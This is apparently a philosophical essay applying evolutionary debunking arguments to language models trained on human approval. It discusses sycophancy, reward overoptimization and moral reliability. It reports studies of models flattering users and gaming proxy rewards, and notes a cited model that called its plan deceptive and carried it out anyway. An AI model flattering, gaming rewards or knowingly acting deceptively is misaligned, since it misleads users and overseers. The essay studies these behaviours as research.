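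The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues offers some direct evidence of a partial relation. Chandna and colleagues measured the starting model's accuracy at about 35%. If that figure also held for the programs the raters saw, the published error rates imply that before training, raters accepted working programs about 36 percentage points more often than faulty ones. After training, correctness was almost unchanged, but the difference had fallen to about 10 to 15 points, which is still positive but less than half its original size.

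Simulations show that a proxy can go from helpful to harmful, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. They suggest that ordinary noise made the gold score lag behind the proxy score from the start, but such noise can't explain why the gold score later fell.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the objection. It treats the reward as true quality plus an error, and assumes the developer limits how far the model can move from its starting point. If very large errors are common enough (a heavy tail), some models within that limit can have arbitrarily high reward but about the same true quality as the starting model.

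An invented example shows why a limit on KL distance doesn't prevent this. Suppose one response in a million contains an error that earns 1,000 extra points of approval. A model that gives such responses 1% of the time gains about 10 points of average approval, though its other responses are no better than before. Its KL distance from the starting model is about 0.08, far less than best-of-10 selection produces.

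This is close to what premise 3 requires, because a huge gain in approval brings no gain in quality. However, the theorem shows only that such models exist, not that training will find them. Its counterpart for less extreme errors shows that if very large errors are rare enough and independent of quality, the best model under a KL penalty is better than the starting model, and its quality can become arbitrarily high. Which result applies to human raters depends on how often they make enormous mistakes, and a correlation among ordinary answers is weak evidence of that.

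In the simplified model by Aouad and colleagues, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of KL distance. A developer can't count on any benefit from optimizing beyond the total distance the data justify.

The objection succeeds in part, because a positive correlation among ordinary responses doesn't guarantee that a heavily optimized model's answers are mostly right, or even better than they were before. But showing that optimizing the proxy has started to do harm isn't enough to establish the coincidence horn. At the peak of Gao and colleagues' curve, a little more optimization has no effect on the gold score, yet that score is higher than at any other point in training. Just past the peak, more optimization lowers the score, but the total effect of training on the proxy is still positive. To claim that training as a whole had brought the model no closer to the truth,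 a defender would have to show that it had lost all of its earlier gains. In Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, this takes about 7.4 times as much KL distance as reaching the peak.

Those curves also compare a proxy with a simulated rater, so they don't show when human approval would stop helping. Outsiders can't tell how far along such a curve a commercial model is. The defender has shown that heavy optimization could destroy the relation, but not that it has.

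### Distrusting some verdicts or all of them

If people know where approval is biased, they can discount a model's answers there and keep relying on it elsewhere. Suppose a model agrees with 95% of users' true beliefs and 40% of their false ones, and half of the beliefs that users express are true. When the model agrees, the user is right about 70% of the time. When it disagrees, the user is wrong about 92% of the time. Someone who knew these rates would discount the model's agreement more than its disagreement.

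Shapira and colleagues' experiment supports this approach, because best-of-*n* selection increased sycophancy only on prompts where agreement earned the higher reward and reduced it on the others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that developers audit and reweight their preference data by kind of claim. That would also be pointless if approval were equally uninformative about correctness for every kind of claim.

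Different groups of raters show the most bias on different kinds of questions. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for the more agreeable response grew from 7.8 points when the stakes were low to 16.3 when they were high, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. A warning to be especially careful with high-stakes questions would therefore suit a model trained on the first dataset better than one trained on the second. These margins include warranted agreement, so they don't measure error directly, but they show that the pattern of bias in one dataset may not hold in another.

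A model can also learn something broader than its raters intended. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when most users' claims in a dataset are valid, raters may have good reasons to reward agreement, but the model may still learn that agreement in general earns reward. It would then learn to flatter even though the raters had favored correct answers. Researchers therefore need to test where the trained model goes wrong, as well as know where raters do.

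Street would probably object that people who distrust only some of their evaluative judgments underestimate how far the influence of natural selection extends. On her account, selection shaped all the evaluative judgments that people began reflecting with, including those they use to correct the rest. For example, a person who rejects the bias against outsiders relies on other judgments that selection also shaped.

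This objection has less force for factual questions, because the answer key doesn't come from the raters' approval. Engineers can examine a stoplight to find out how it detects cars, and a program's output can show that it is faulty whatever anyone thinks of its style. People can therefore use these checks to find where approval misleads. This doesn't settle whether similar checks exist for moral questions.

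Street's argument also claims both that selection influenced nearly all our judgments and that this influence was unrelated to their truth. The first claim can be true without the second. For example, a scale that adds 50 grams to every reading still gives higher readings for heavier objects. Similarly, showing that approval influences all of a model's verdicts would support premise 2 of the recast argument but not premise 3. Street calls the whole stock of judgments contaminated because she has already supposed, on this horn of her dilemma, that the influence had nothing to do with truth, so the breadth of the influence can't be evidence for that supposition.

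Skarsaune argues that if pleasure is usually good, natural selection pushed people toward the truth in central matters such as health, happiness and social standing, where its influence was also strongest. It may have pushed them away from the truth in more peripheral matters, but its influence there seems weaker. He notes that Christian ethics rejects returning ill for ill, that Nietzsche rejected the admiration of altruism, and that most people he knows reject giving outsiders a lower moral status.

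Skarsaune's argument depends on the moral assumption that pleasure is usually good and pain is usually bad, and Street would say that he has no right to assume this. Skarsaune accepts that if the assumption is false, many or most of our evaluative beliefs are probably false too. He thinks a realist can accept this, because it would be true on any view. At the least, his account shows that an influence can affect every part of a person's values without being equally misleading in all of them.

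However, his pattern may not apply to approval. He can hope that the distorting influences are weak because people have managed to resist them, but in Chatbot Arena the preference for agreement was stronger when more was at stake. The pressure might therefore be greatest where a mistake would matter most. This makes selective distrust harder in practice, but it doesn't make it more reasonable to distrust everything.

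### A strong, a moderate and a weak conclusion

The strong conclusion is that approval is unrelated to correctness, so a model trained on approval could be right only by coincidence. To establish this for factual questions, researchers would have to find that raters approve of right and wrong answers equally often across many topics, and that approval stays the same when answers are changed from true to false without altering their style. Without the second test, a lack of correlation could hide a real preference for truth. For a trained model, researchers would also need to show that nothing else in its training had led it toward correct answers. Existing evidence suggests that raters do not approve of right and wrong answers equally often, and the raters' tests of programs count against the second requirement.

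A moderate conclusion is that approval usually favours correct answers but becomes less reliable, or even misleading, under certain conditions, such as heavy optimization or a user who holds a false belief. The findings already support much of this. To establish it, researchers would need to have the same people rate a model's answers at many stages of training, using a sound task and an independent answer key. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment covers only two of those stages, before training and after. Researchers would also need to test whether a bias learned in one place spreads to others, because selective distrust works only if someone can find out where the errors are.

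The evidence supports the weak conclusion that approval and correctness differ, and that people sometimes prefer a wrong answer in a predictable way. One repeatable bias is enough to establish this, and researchers have found several. But it doesn't follow that approved answers are correct only by coincidence. Doctors and teachers also make predictable mistakes, and that doesn't make it a coincidence when they are right.

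## Whether findings about factual questions carry over to moral ones

We know that doctors and teachers are usually right because we can see whether patients recover and look up what teachers say. Nobody can check a moral verdict in this way. Anyone who uses the studies of sycophancy and overoptimization to cast doubt on a model's moral verdicts therefore has to argue from the questions we can check to the ones we can't. The argument goes roughly like this:

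1. Where we can check approval against the truth, it partly strays from the truth.
2. It strays further as questions get harder for raters to check.
3. Nobody can check moral claims against an agreed standard.
4. So approval probably strays from moral truth too, and at least as far as it does on hard factual questions.

The measurements support step 1 but limit what the argument can establish. On factual questions, approval is usually a biased but useful guide. Induction from these cases suggests the same elsewhere, not that approval is unrelated to the truth. A downward trend in accuracy doesn't change this, because accuracy can fall as questions get harder and then level off.

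Step 2 relies mainly on two results: raters did worse on claims that Claude 2 rated as plausible, and on sentences for which Google DeepMind's fact-checker had low confidence. Both results come from questions with known answers. Applying the trend to moral questions extends it beyond the range in which anyone observed it, where the relationship can change (extremal Goodhart).

### Hard to check and impossible to check

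A factual question is hard to check when a rater lacks time, tools or training, but someone else may have the answer, and more effort usually brings the rater closer to it. Moral questions are hard to check because there is no procedure whose result all sides would accept, however long people spend on them. Some moral questions are still much easier to judge than others.

| | An agreed check exists | No agreed check exists |
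|---|---|---|
| Easy for most raters | Can sound travel through a vacuum? | Is it wrong to torture a child for fun? |
| Hard for most raters | Do all cells have a nucleus? | May you push one person off a footbridge to save five? |

How hard an answer is to check is a separate matter from whether there is an agreed way to check it. The studies of difficulty compared factual questions that are easy to check with ones that are hard to check. Extending their findings to morality means moving to questions with no agreed check, and the studies didn't measure the effect of that move.

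The lack of an answer key wouldn't by itself make raters less accurate. Sharma and colleagues told their crowd-workers not to look anything up, so the workers had to rely on what they already knew, and the researchers' answer key couldn't have improved their choices. In a moral experiment, researchers couldn't measure the raters' accuracy without a key, but the ratings would be the same.

Checks matter more for the beliefs raters already hold before they start. Physicists tested whether sound can travel through a vacuum and teachers passed on the result, so most people believe that it can't. If morality has no comparable way of correcting mistakes, a false moral belief could last for centuries, and all the raters might share it. This is a reason to expect larger errors on moral questions, but how strong a reason depends on how well moral discussion corrects mistakes without an agreed test.

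Some findings about factual questions carry over to moral ones because many moral verdicts depend on facts, such as whether a landlord knew about the mould in a flat. A persuasive falsehood about those facts can lead to a wrong verdict. We also have direct evidence that models soften their moral criticism when the person who acted is the user, so we don't need to infer that bias from factual questions.

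### How a truth could reach a rater

The facts about how stoplights detect cars can influence a rater through ordinary causes. A wire loop under the road detects metal, engineers describe how it works, and a rater who reads the description prefers the correct answer. If stoplights weighed cars instead, engineers would describe them differently, and the rater would prefer a different answer. This is why raters' preferences can track the facts on many factual questions.

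Raters make mistakes for reasons such as haste, a liking for agreement and trust in confident prose. Because these causes lie in the raters, they can affect judgment on any topic. The causes of error therefore carry over to moral questions more reliably than the causes of accuracy. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that approval is unrelated to moral truth. Whether moral truths can influence raters depends on which kind of moral realism is correct.

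Non-naturalist realists think that moral truths are not reducible to natural facts and don't cause anything. On this view, an act's wrongness plays no part in causing a rater's preference, so even if approval matches the truth on factual questions about stoplights, that is no reason to expect it to match the truth on moral questions. The realist would need some other explanation for a match between approval and moral truth.

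Naturalist realists think that moral facts are natural facts, much as water is H₂O. If the wrongness of ignoring the mould consists in the harm to the tenant's child, a rater who reads that the child fell ill has learned the morally important fact. The rater's approval could then depend on that fact just as it depends on facts about stoplights.

Street thinks this only moves the problem. Our judgments might respond to one set of natural facts while the moral facts are identical with another. To identify the moral facts, naturalists rely on their best moral theory, which they build from judgments that selection shaped. They must then explain how selection could have led people to the truth about which natural facts are the moral ones, and Street finds it even harder to see how knowing that could have helped anyone survive.

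A rater can notice that one response would comfort a user and that another would make the user face a mistake. The rater's choice between them shows which effect the rater valued more, not which matters more morally. Two groups of raters could agree on every natural fact about the responses and still reward opposite ones.

A realist might say instead that moral insight is a by-product of general intelligence. People can do astrophysics even though our ancestors gained nothing from understanding stars, and a model that learned to reason on mathematics problems might likewise become better at ethics. Street answers that astrophysics extends a more basic ability to understand our surroundings, which selection favoured because it was accurate. The realist must also posit a basic moral ability and explain whether it arose by luck or because it tracked moral truth. Street's point seems partly right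 for models. Better reasoning can expose contradictions and factual mistakes in a moral argument, but the model still gets its moral premises from human text and ratings.

Street says that her dilemma applies to any causal influence on our values if two conditions hold. The influence must be extensive enough that treating it as a distortion leads to scepticism, and there must be a better scientific explanation of it than the tracking account, which says that it led us towards the truth. Approval doesn't clearly meet the first condition, because models also learn moral opinions in pretraining. On factual questions it often doesn't meet the second, because raters respond to the truth. Whether it meets the second condition on moral questions is in dispute.

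### A defence of moral tracking

Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that philosophers have dismissed moral tracking too quickly. He considers three common objections: that it assumes moral truths a rival theory can do without, that it isn't obvious how moral truths would help anyone survive, and that the rival theory explains our moral judgments better.

Artiga argues that the parsimony objection fails because Street's dilemma assumes realism for the sake of argument, and so can't then object to the extra moral truths that realism posits. The objection about survival is a general doubt about whether moral facts can cause anything, and realists have already offered answers to it. He compares it to arguing that angels probably can't affect the world and then that our beliefs about angels therefore can't track them, where the second argument adds nothing to the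 first.

Artiga's most useful reply here is to Street's adaptive link account, which says that moral judgments spread because of their effects on behaviour. He argues that they could have spread this way and also tracked the truth. Crickets and cockroaches have fine hairs that sense moving air, which often means that a predator is near. The hairs trigger nerve cells that make the insect flee in the opposite direction. Selection favoured this system because fleeing saved insects' lives, but fleeing helped only because the nerve cells fired often enough when a predator was really there. Accurate detection would have been useless to an insect that couldn't move. Street objects that a judgment's truth alone doesn't explain why selection favoured it, but accuracy alone doesn't explain why selection favoured any sense organ either.

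The same reasoning applies to preference training. It strengthens a response because raters like it, which doesn't settle whether the response is true. A model may learn to say that stoplights detect metal because raters like that answer, and they may like it because they know it is true. So evidence that a moral phrase or verdict spreads by pleasing raters doesn't by itself show that approval is unrelated to moral truth.

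In the insect example, predators would soon eat a cricket whose nerve cells fired at random. A defender of moral tracking still has to identify something that similarly makes true moral verdicts do better than false ones. A naturalist could say that bad advice hurts people and that raters notice the harm. It is much harder to see what a non-naturalist could say. Artiga claims only that the usual reasons for rejecting moral tracking fail, not that it actually happened.

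*Scientific Unity in Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* argues that realists have another advantage because they can use one tracking account to explain both moral judgments and judgments about evidence, whereas some antirealists need a different account for each. But the paper concedes that an antirealist who applies the adaptive link account to both has the simplest theory. Either way, we couldn't infer from a theory's simplicity whether raters respond to moral truth.

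### Sorting with contaminated tools

People reflect on the values that selection or training gave them, and they have changed their minds about slavery and the treatment of outsiders. Street agrees that reflection has greatly influenced our values, but she compares it to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools, because people can test their judgments only against other judgments that selection also shaped.

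This argument depends on each intuition being right more often than not. Suppose a person settles a moral question by consulting 11 intuitions, whose errors are independent, and following the majority. If each intuition is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time. If each is right 50% of the time, so is the majority, and if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time.

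Reflection of this kind can only strengthen an existing relation to the truth. Street's conclusion therefore depends on her supposition, on this horn of the dilemma, that our moral intuitions have no favourable relation to the truth to start with. If they are even slightly better than chance and their errors are mostly independent, reflection could improve them considerably. Independence matters because a bias common to all 11 intuitions wouldn't cancel out.

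Factual inquiry faces a milder version of the same difficulty. Scientists also test beliefs against other beliefs, and the answer key to a question about stoplights records what engineers believe. Street says factual inquiry differs because our beliefs about fires and other surroundings were mostly right to begin with, so scientists could build on them and correct the rest.

The engineers' beliefs also depend very little on what raters enjoy reading. Someone who doubts those beliefs can drive a car over the wire loop and watch the light. In a moral study, the people who write the answer key may share the raters' upbringing, sympathies and dislike of harsh answers. Using more careful raters would remove errors that come from haste, but not errors that careful people share.

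A model that reviews its own moral verdicts is in a similar position. It can use the flip test to discover that one of two verdicts is wrong, but it has to decide which one by using other moral judgments that came from the same training.

### Whether we need evidence of error

Much depends on who has the burden of proof. In *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, the philosopher Vavova distinguishes two principles a debunker might use. Under the stricter one, you can't rationally keep a belief unless you have good independent reason to think it is true. Under the weaker one, you can't rationally keep it if you have good independent reason to think it is mistaken.

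According to Vavova, Street relies on the stricter principle and illustrates it with a belief about a US president. Someone who learned it at school has reason to think the process led to the truth, but someone who got it from a hypnotist does not. Street thinks evolution is more like a careless hypnotist than a teacher. If a realist replies that pain is bad and that selection led us to believe so, Street calls the reply "trivially question-begging", because it assumes the kind of judgment that is in doubt.

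Vavova agrees that such a reply looks suspicious, but objects that the stricter principle would also undermine perception. We can test our eyes against our ears, but if we set aside everything we have learned through the senses, we cannot show that the senses are reliable. We would also lose the evidence for evolution, which the argument started from. She therefore thinks the debunker should use the weaker principle and provide actual evidence of error.

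Evolution alone doesn't provide such evidence, because we would also need to know that adaptive moral beliefs differ from true ones. We might cite racism as an example, because suspicion of people who look different may have been useful but is morally wrong. However, calling it wrong relies on a moral belief. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, presents this as a dilemma. If we may rely on some moral beliefs, we can use them to correct the rest. Otherwise, we have no idea what morality requires, and so no reason to think that evolution led us away from it.

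Vavova considers the objection that a random process is unreliable whatever the truth is. Suppose you try to find out who the 19th US president was by drawing one of 45 names from a hat. You would be right about 2% of the time, and you seem able to know this without knowing any history. Vavova answers that you already know a good deal about the subject, including that nothing guides your hand to the right name. A debunker would likewise have to argue, rather than assume, that selection has no connection with moral truth.

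The research on approval partly meets her demand. Its evidence that raters favour agreement and confident falsehoods comes from questions about cells and sound, so it doesn't presuppose any moral belief. Evolutionary debunkers have no evidence quite like this. To apply it to morality, we need only assume that being in the right doesn't depend on who is asking or how confident a response sounds. This is a moral assumption, but almost everyone accepts it.

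That assumption also makes correction possible, as Vavova's dilemma implies. Someone who knows that a model's answers favour the person asking can describe a dispute from the other side's point of view, or discount the model's reassurance. The evidence is therefore a reason to distrust particular verdicts, but it doesn't show that most of a model's moral verdicts are wrong.

A defender of the recast argument could rely instead on premise 5 and the number of possible moral outlooks. Vavova notes that Street sometimes argues this way about coherent systems of values. Vavova objects that the number of possible systems would be just as large if we knew nothing about evolution. It would also be just as large if nobody had ever measured sycophancy. The number of possible outlooks is a problem only if we already have reason to think the process was unrelated to the truth, and the studies of factual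 questions found that it was partly related.

Vavova acknowledges that her argument tries to show that we lack good reason to think our moral beliefs are mistaken, not that they are true. It therefore gives developers no positive evidence that a model's moral verdicts are reliable.

### One cause behind both approval and truth

Skarsaune's account of pleasure is one of several third-factor accounts. Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, holds that the hardest thing for a realist to explain is the correlation between moral beliefs and moral truths. His explanation starts from the claim that survival or reproductive success is at least somewhat good. If it is, selection has pushed creatures toward a true belief by favouring those that value survival.

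The philosopher Erik Wielenberg assumes that creatures like us have rights. On his account, the mental abilities that give a creature rights also enable it to believe that it has them, so the belief and its truth have a common source. *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* points out that each account of this type begins by assuming a substantive moral claim.

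A developer could give a similar account of approval. Suppose raters mostly prefer responses that help people, and helping people is at least somewhat good. Training on approval would then push a model toward good advice, even if moral truth didn't influence any rater.

Researchers could test the first assumption by following people for several months and measuring whether the advice they approved of had helped them. The evidence so far is mixed. A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, but in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred a chatbot that took their side, and it made them less willing to repair a damaged relationship. People can therefore approve of advice that doesn't help them in the personal disputes where moral advice matters most. The second assumption, that helping people is good, is a moral claim that no follow-up study could establish.

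Some third-factor accounts rely on the badness of pain or the goodness of pleasure. Street replies with a dilemma about how to define pain. If we define it without mentioning whether the person dislikes it, a patient with a broken leg could take a drug and come to enjoy the pain, and it seems implausible that the sensation alone would still give the patient a reason to stop it. If we instead define pain as a sensation that the creature is inclined to avoid, its badness depends on the creature's attitude toward it, so it isn't the kind of independent truth the realist wanted. She thinks the same argument works for pleasure.

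A realist could answer that some truths about attitudes may be independent of what anyone thinks. Perhaps it is bad for a creature to undergo what it strongly dislikes, even if everyone approves of it. In any case, Street's reply doesn't affect accounts that begin with survival or rights. Her main answer to those is again that they assume what is in question.

Vavova compares that fault to a patient whose optometrist suspects colour blindness. The patient points to a chair and says that it is blue and looks blue, so nothing can be wrong. This wouldn't reassure the optometrist. But if we can't even assume that pain is usually bad, it is unclear whether we are still talking about morality.

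Third-factor accounts can't prove to a sceptic that our moral beliefs are reliable, but they show that a realist can deny that moral truth has any causal influence without accepting that true beliefs are a coincidence. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), a teaching handout, makes the broader point that tracking and coincidence don't seem to be the only options. The same is true of approval, so premise 3 of the recast argument wouldn't follow even if no moral truth ever influenced a rater.

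### Could the beliefs easily have been false?

The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane has proposed testing whether beliefs could easily have been false, which depends less on where they come from. A true belief fails this test if the truth could easily have been different while the belief stayed the same, or if the person could easily have formed a false belief instead. Many realists think basic moral truths couldn't have been different, so if cruelty for fun is wrong, it would have been wrong under any evolutionary history. The debunker then has to show that we could easily have had different moral beliefs.

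Street's imagined histories are possible, but that doesn't mean they could easily have happened to us. She describes a species that evolved more like lions, one more like bonobos, for whom sex with many partners would seem called for in all kinds of circumstances, and one more like the social insects, whose members care intensely about the community but hardly at all about their own survival. To evolve in these ways, our ancestors would have needed very different bodies and ways of life. Strong selection for caring about one's children might even help the realist, because it would make the belief that we should care for them hard to lose.

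But a belief can pass the test even when its truth looks like the kind of luck that troubles Street. A hypnotist, for example, might give everyone the same belief about a difficult theorem without knowing whether it is true. If the theorem happens to be true, and nothing could easily have changed the hypnotist's choice, the belief couldn't easily have been false, yet the people who hold it still have no good reason to believe it.

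The test is much more practical with language models, because a developer can retrain a model on different raters' preferences, while nobody can rerun human evolution. The developer would train two copies of the same model with the same prompts and method, but collect the preferences for each copy from a different group of people. Both copies would then answer the same moral questions.

If the two copies disagreed on 30% of yes-or-no questions with determinate answers, their average error would be at least 15%, because one copy must be wrong whenever they disagree, just as one verdict must be wrong when a model reverses itself. The disagreement would also show how easily the verdicts could have been different, since hiring different raters is a much smaller change than descending from bonobos. A model's verdicts could therefore fail Clarke-Doane's test even if basic human moral beliefs pass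 it.

Some results suggest that the choice of raters might matter. Chatbot Arena's voters and Community Alignment's annotators differed over validating invalid moral claims. But the starting model matters too, since similar preference data made Tülu 3 slightly more lenient toward Reddit posters who had been blamed and SmolLM3 much less lenient. A fair test would therefore have to vary only the raters.

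Agreement between the copies would be harder to interpret. Both groups of raters might have responded to moral truth, or they might have shared a bias. Preference training might also have barely changed the moral opinions that the model learned from text. The developer could test this last possibility by training a third copy on ratings from people told to reward callous advice. If that copy's moral verdicts barely changed, premise 2, which says that approval strongly shapes moral verdicts, would look doubtful.

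Suppose two copies of a model were trained on ratings from different groups, and all the raters had time to look things up. If the copies then gave nearly the same factual answers but different moral ones, this would suggest that shared facts had made the groups' factual ratings similar and that nothing comparable had influenced their moral ratings. It wouldn't prove that moral truth had no influence, because one group might have seen it more clearly than the other.

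Even if a model's moral beliefs passed every such test, the question of what to do would remain. Clarke-Doane (2026) argues in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* that knowing what we ought to do, understood as knowledge of a fact, doesn't settle that question. Højmark and colleagues found something loosely similar in a model that called its plan deceptive and carried it out anyway.

### If moral truth depends on attitudes

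Antirealists such as Street can treat the inference quite differently. If moral truth depends on which judgments would survive full reflection, approval is evidence about the attitudes that determine it. The important gap is between what a hurried or flattered rater approves of and what the relevant people would approve of after reflection. Researchers can partly measure that gap by giving raters more time, more information and both sides of a dispute. Moral uncertainty then becomes much more like difficulty in checking a fact, and the factual findings about haste and flattery carry over more directly. Approval can still be wrong, and whose reflection counts remains a difficult question. Dale and Saad add that some debunking worries remain even if morality depends on attitudes. If someone thinks that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this view after learning how it evolved,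 then evidence about its evolution is evidence against it.

### What debunking would mean for developers

According to the most ambitious debunking argument that Dale and Saad consider, evolution has left our values deeply and irreparably mistaken. If so, developers would have no good way to choose values for a model. Telling it to follow whichever moral theory is true wouldn't help, because they would be relying on their own suspect judgment when they chose that instruction.

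Weaker arguments would change the choice of values without making it impossible. Dale and Saad suggest that such arguments might lead developers to remove some values, give others more weight, or take seriously a moral view they had dismissed. They could also affect whose preferences should count. If developers planned to combine many people's preferences, evidence that some came from hostility to outsiders might be a reason to leave those out. Research on sycophancy could be used in a similar way, since it can identify preferences that come from flattery or haste.

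A model might also encounter these arguments itself. Dale and Saad imagine training a model to reject prejudice against animals because the prejudice has tribal origins. The model might then overgeneralize and stop valuing friends and family, because those attachments also have tribal origins. A model that learned to distrust values because of their causes could also apply the argument to the values it got from training, since imperfect people chose those values and influenced them in ways that didn't track the truth.

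Dale and Saad doubt that ordinary feedback from human raters can prepare a model to respond well to debunking arguments. Adults receive feedback from other people all their lives, yet it would be reckless to base a high-stakes decision on how an ordinary adult responds to such an argument. Dale and Saad would rather use feedback to train the model to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action. They also think it is safer for a model to change its values too little than too much, because people can correct too little change later, while a bad change of values in a powerful system could be catastrophic.

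Asking an overseer doesn't remove the problem with approval, because the overseer can also be hurried, flattered or persuaded by a bad argument. The proposal works best if the overseer can take time and consult people who disagree, and if refusing permission does little harm.

Dale and Saad propose a parliament of AI systems with different outlooks, which can act only when most or all of its members agree. As a toy example, they suggest three copies of GPT-4, one arguing as a utilitarian, one as a deontologist (who judges acts by duties and rules) and one as a defender of common-sense morality. The members receive a debunking argument against the belief that premature death is bad. They then vote on whether to kill a person in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is hypothetical. If the vote must be unanimous, one vote against prevents the killing.

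The parliament can be useful without discovering moral truth, as long as its members are unlikely to make the same disastrous mistake together. Three copies of one model may not meet that condition, because they all learned from the same raters and could share a bias despite their different roles. Dale and Saad also suggest varying the members' design and training data. The research on approval is a reason to vary the raters as well.
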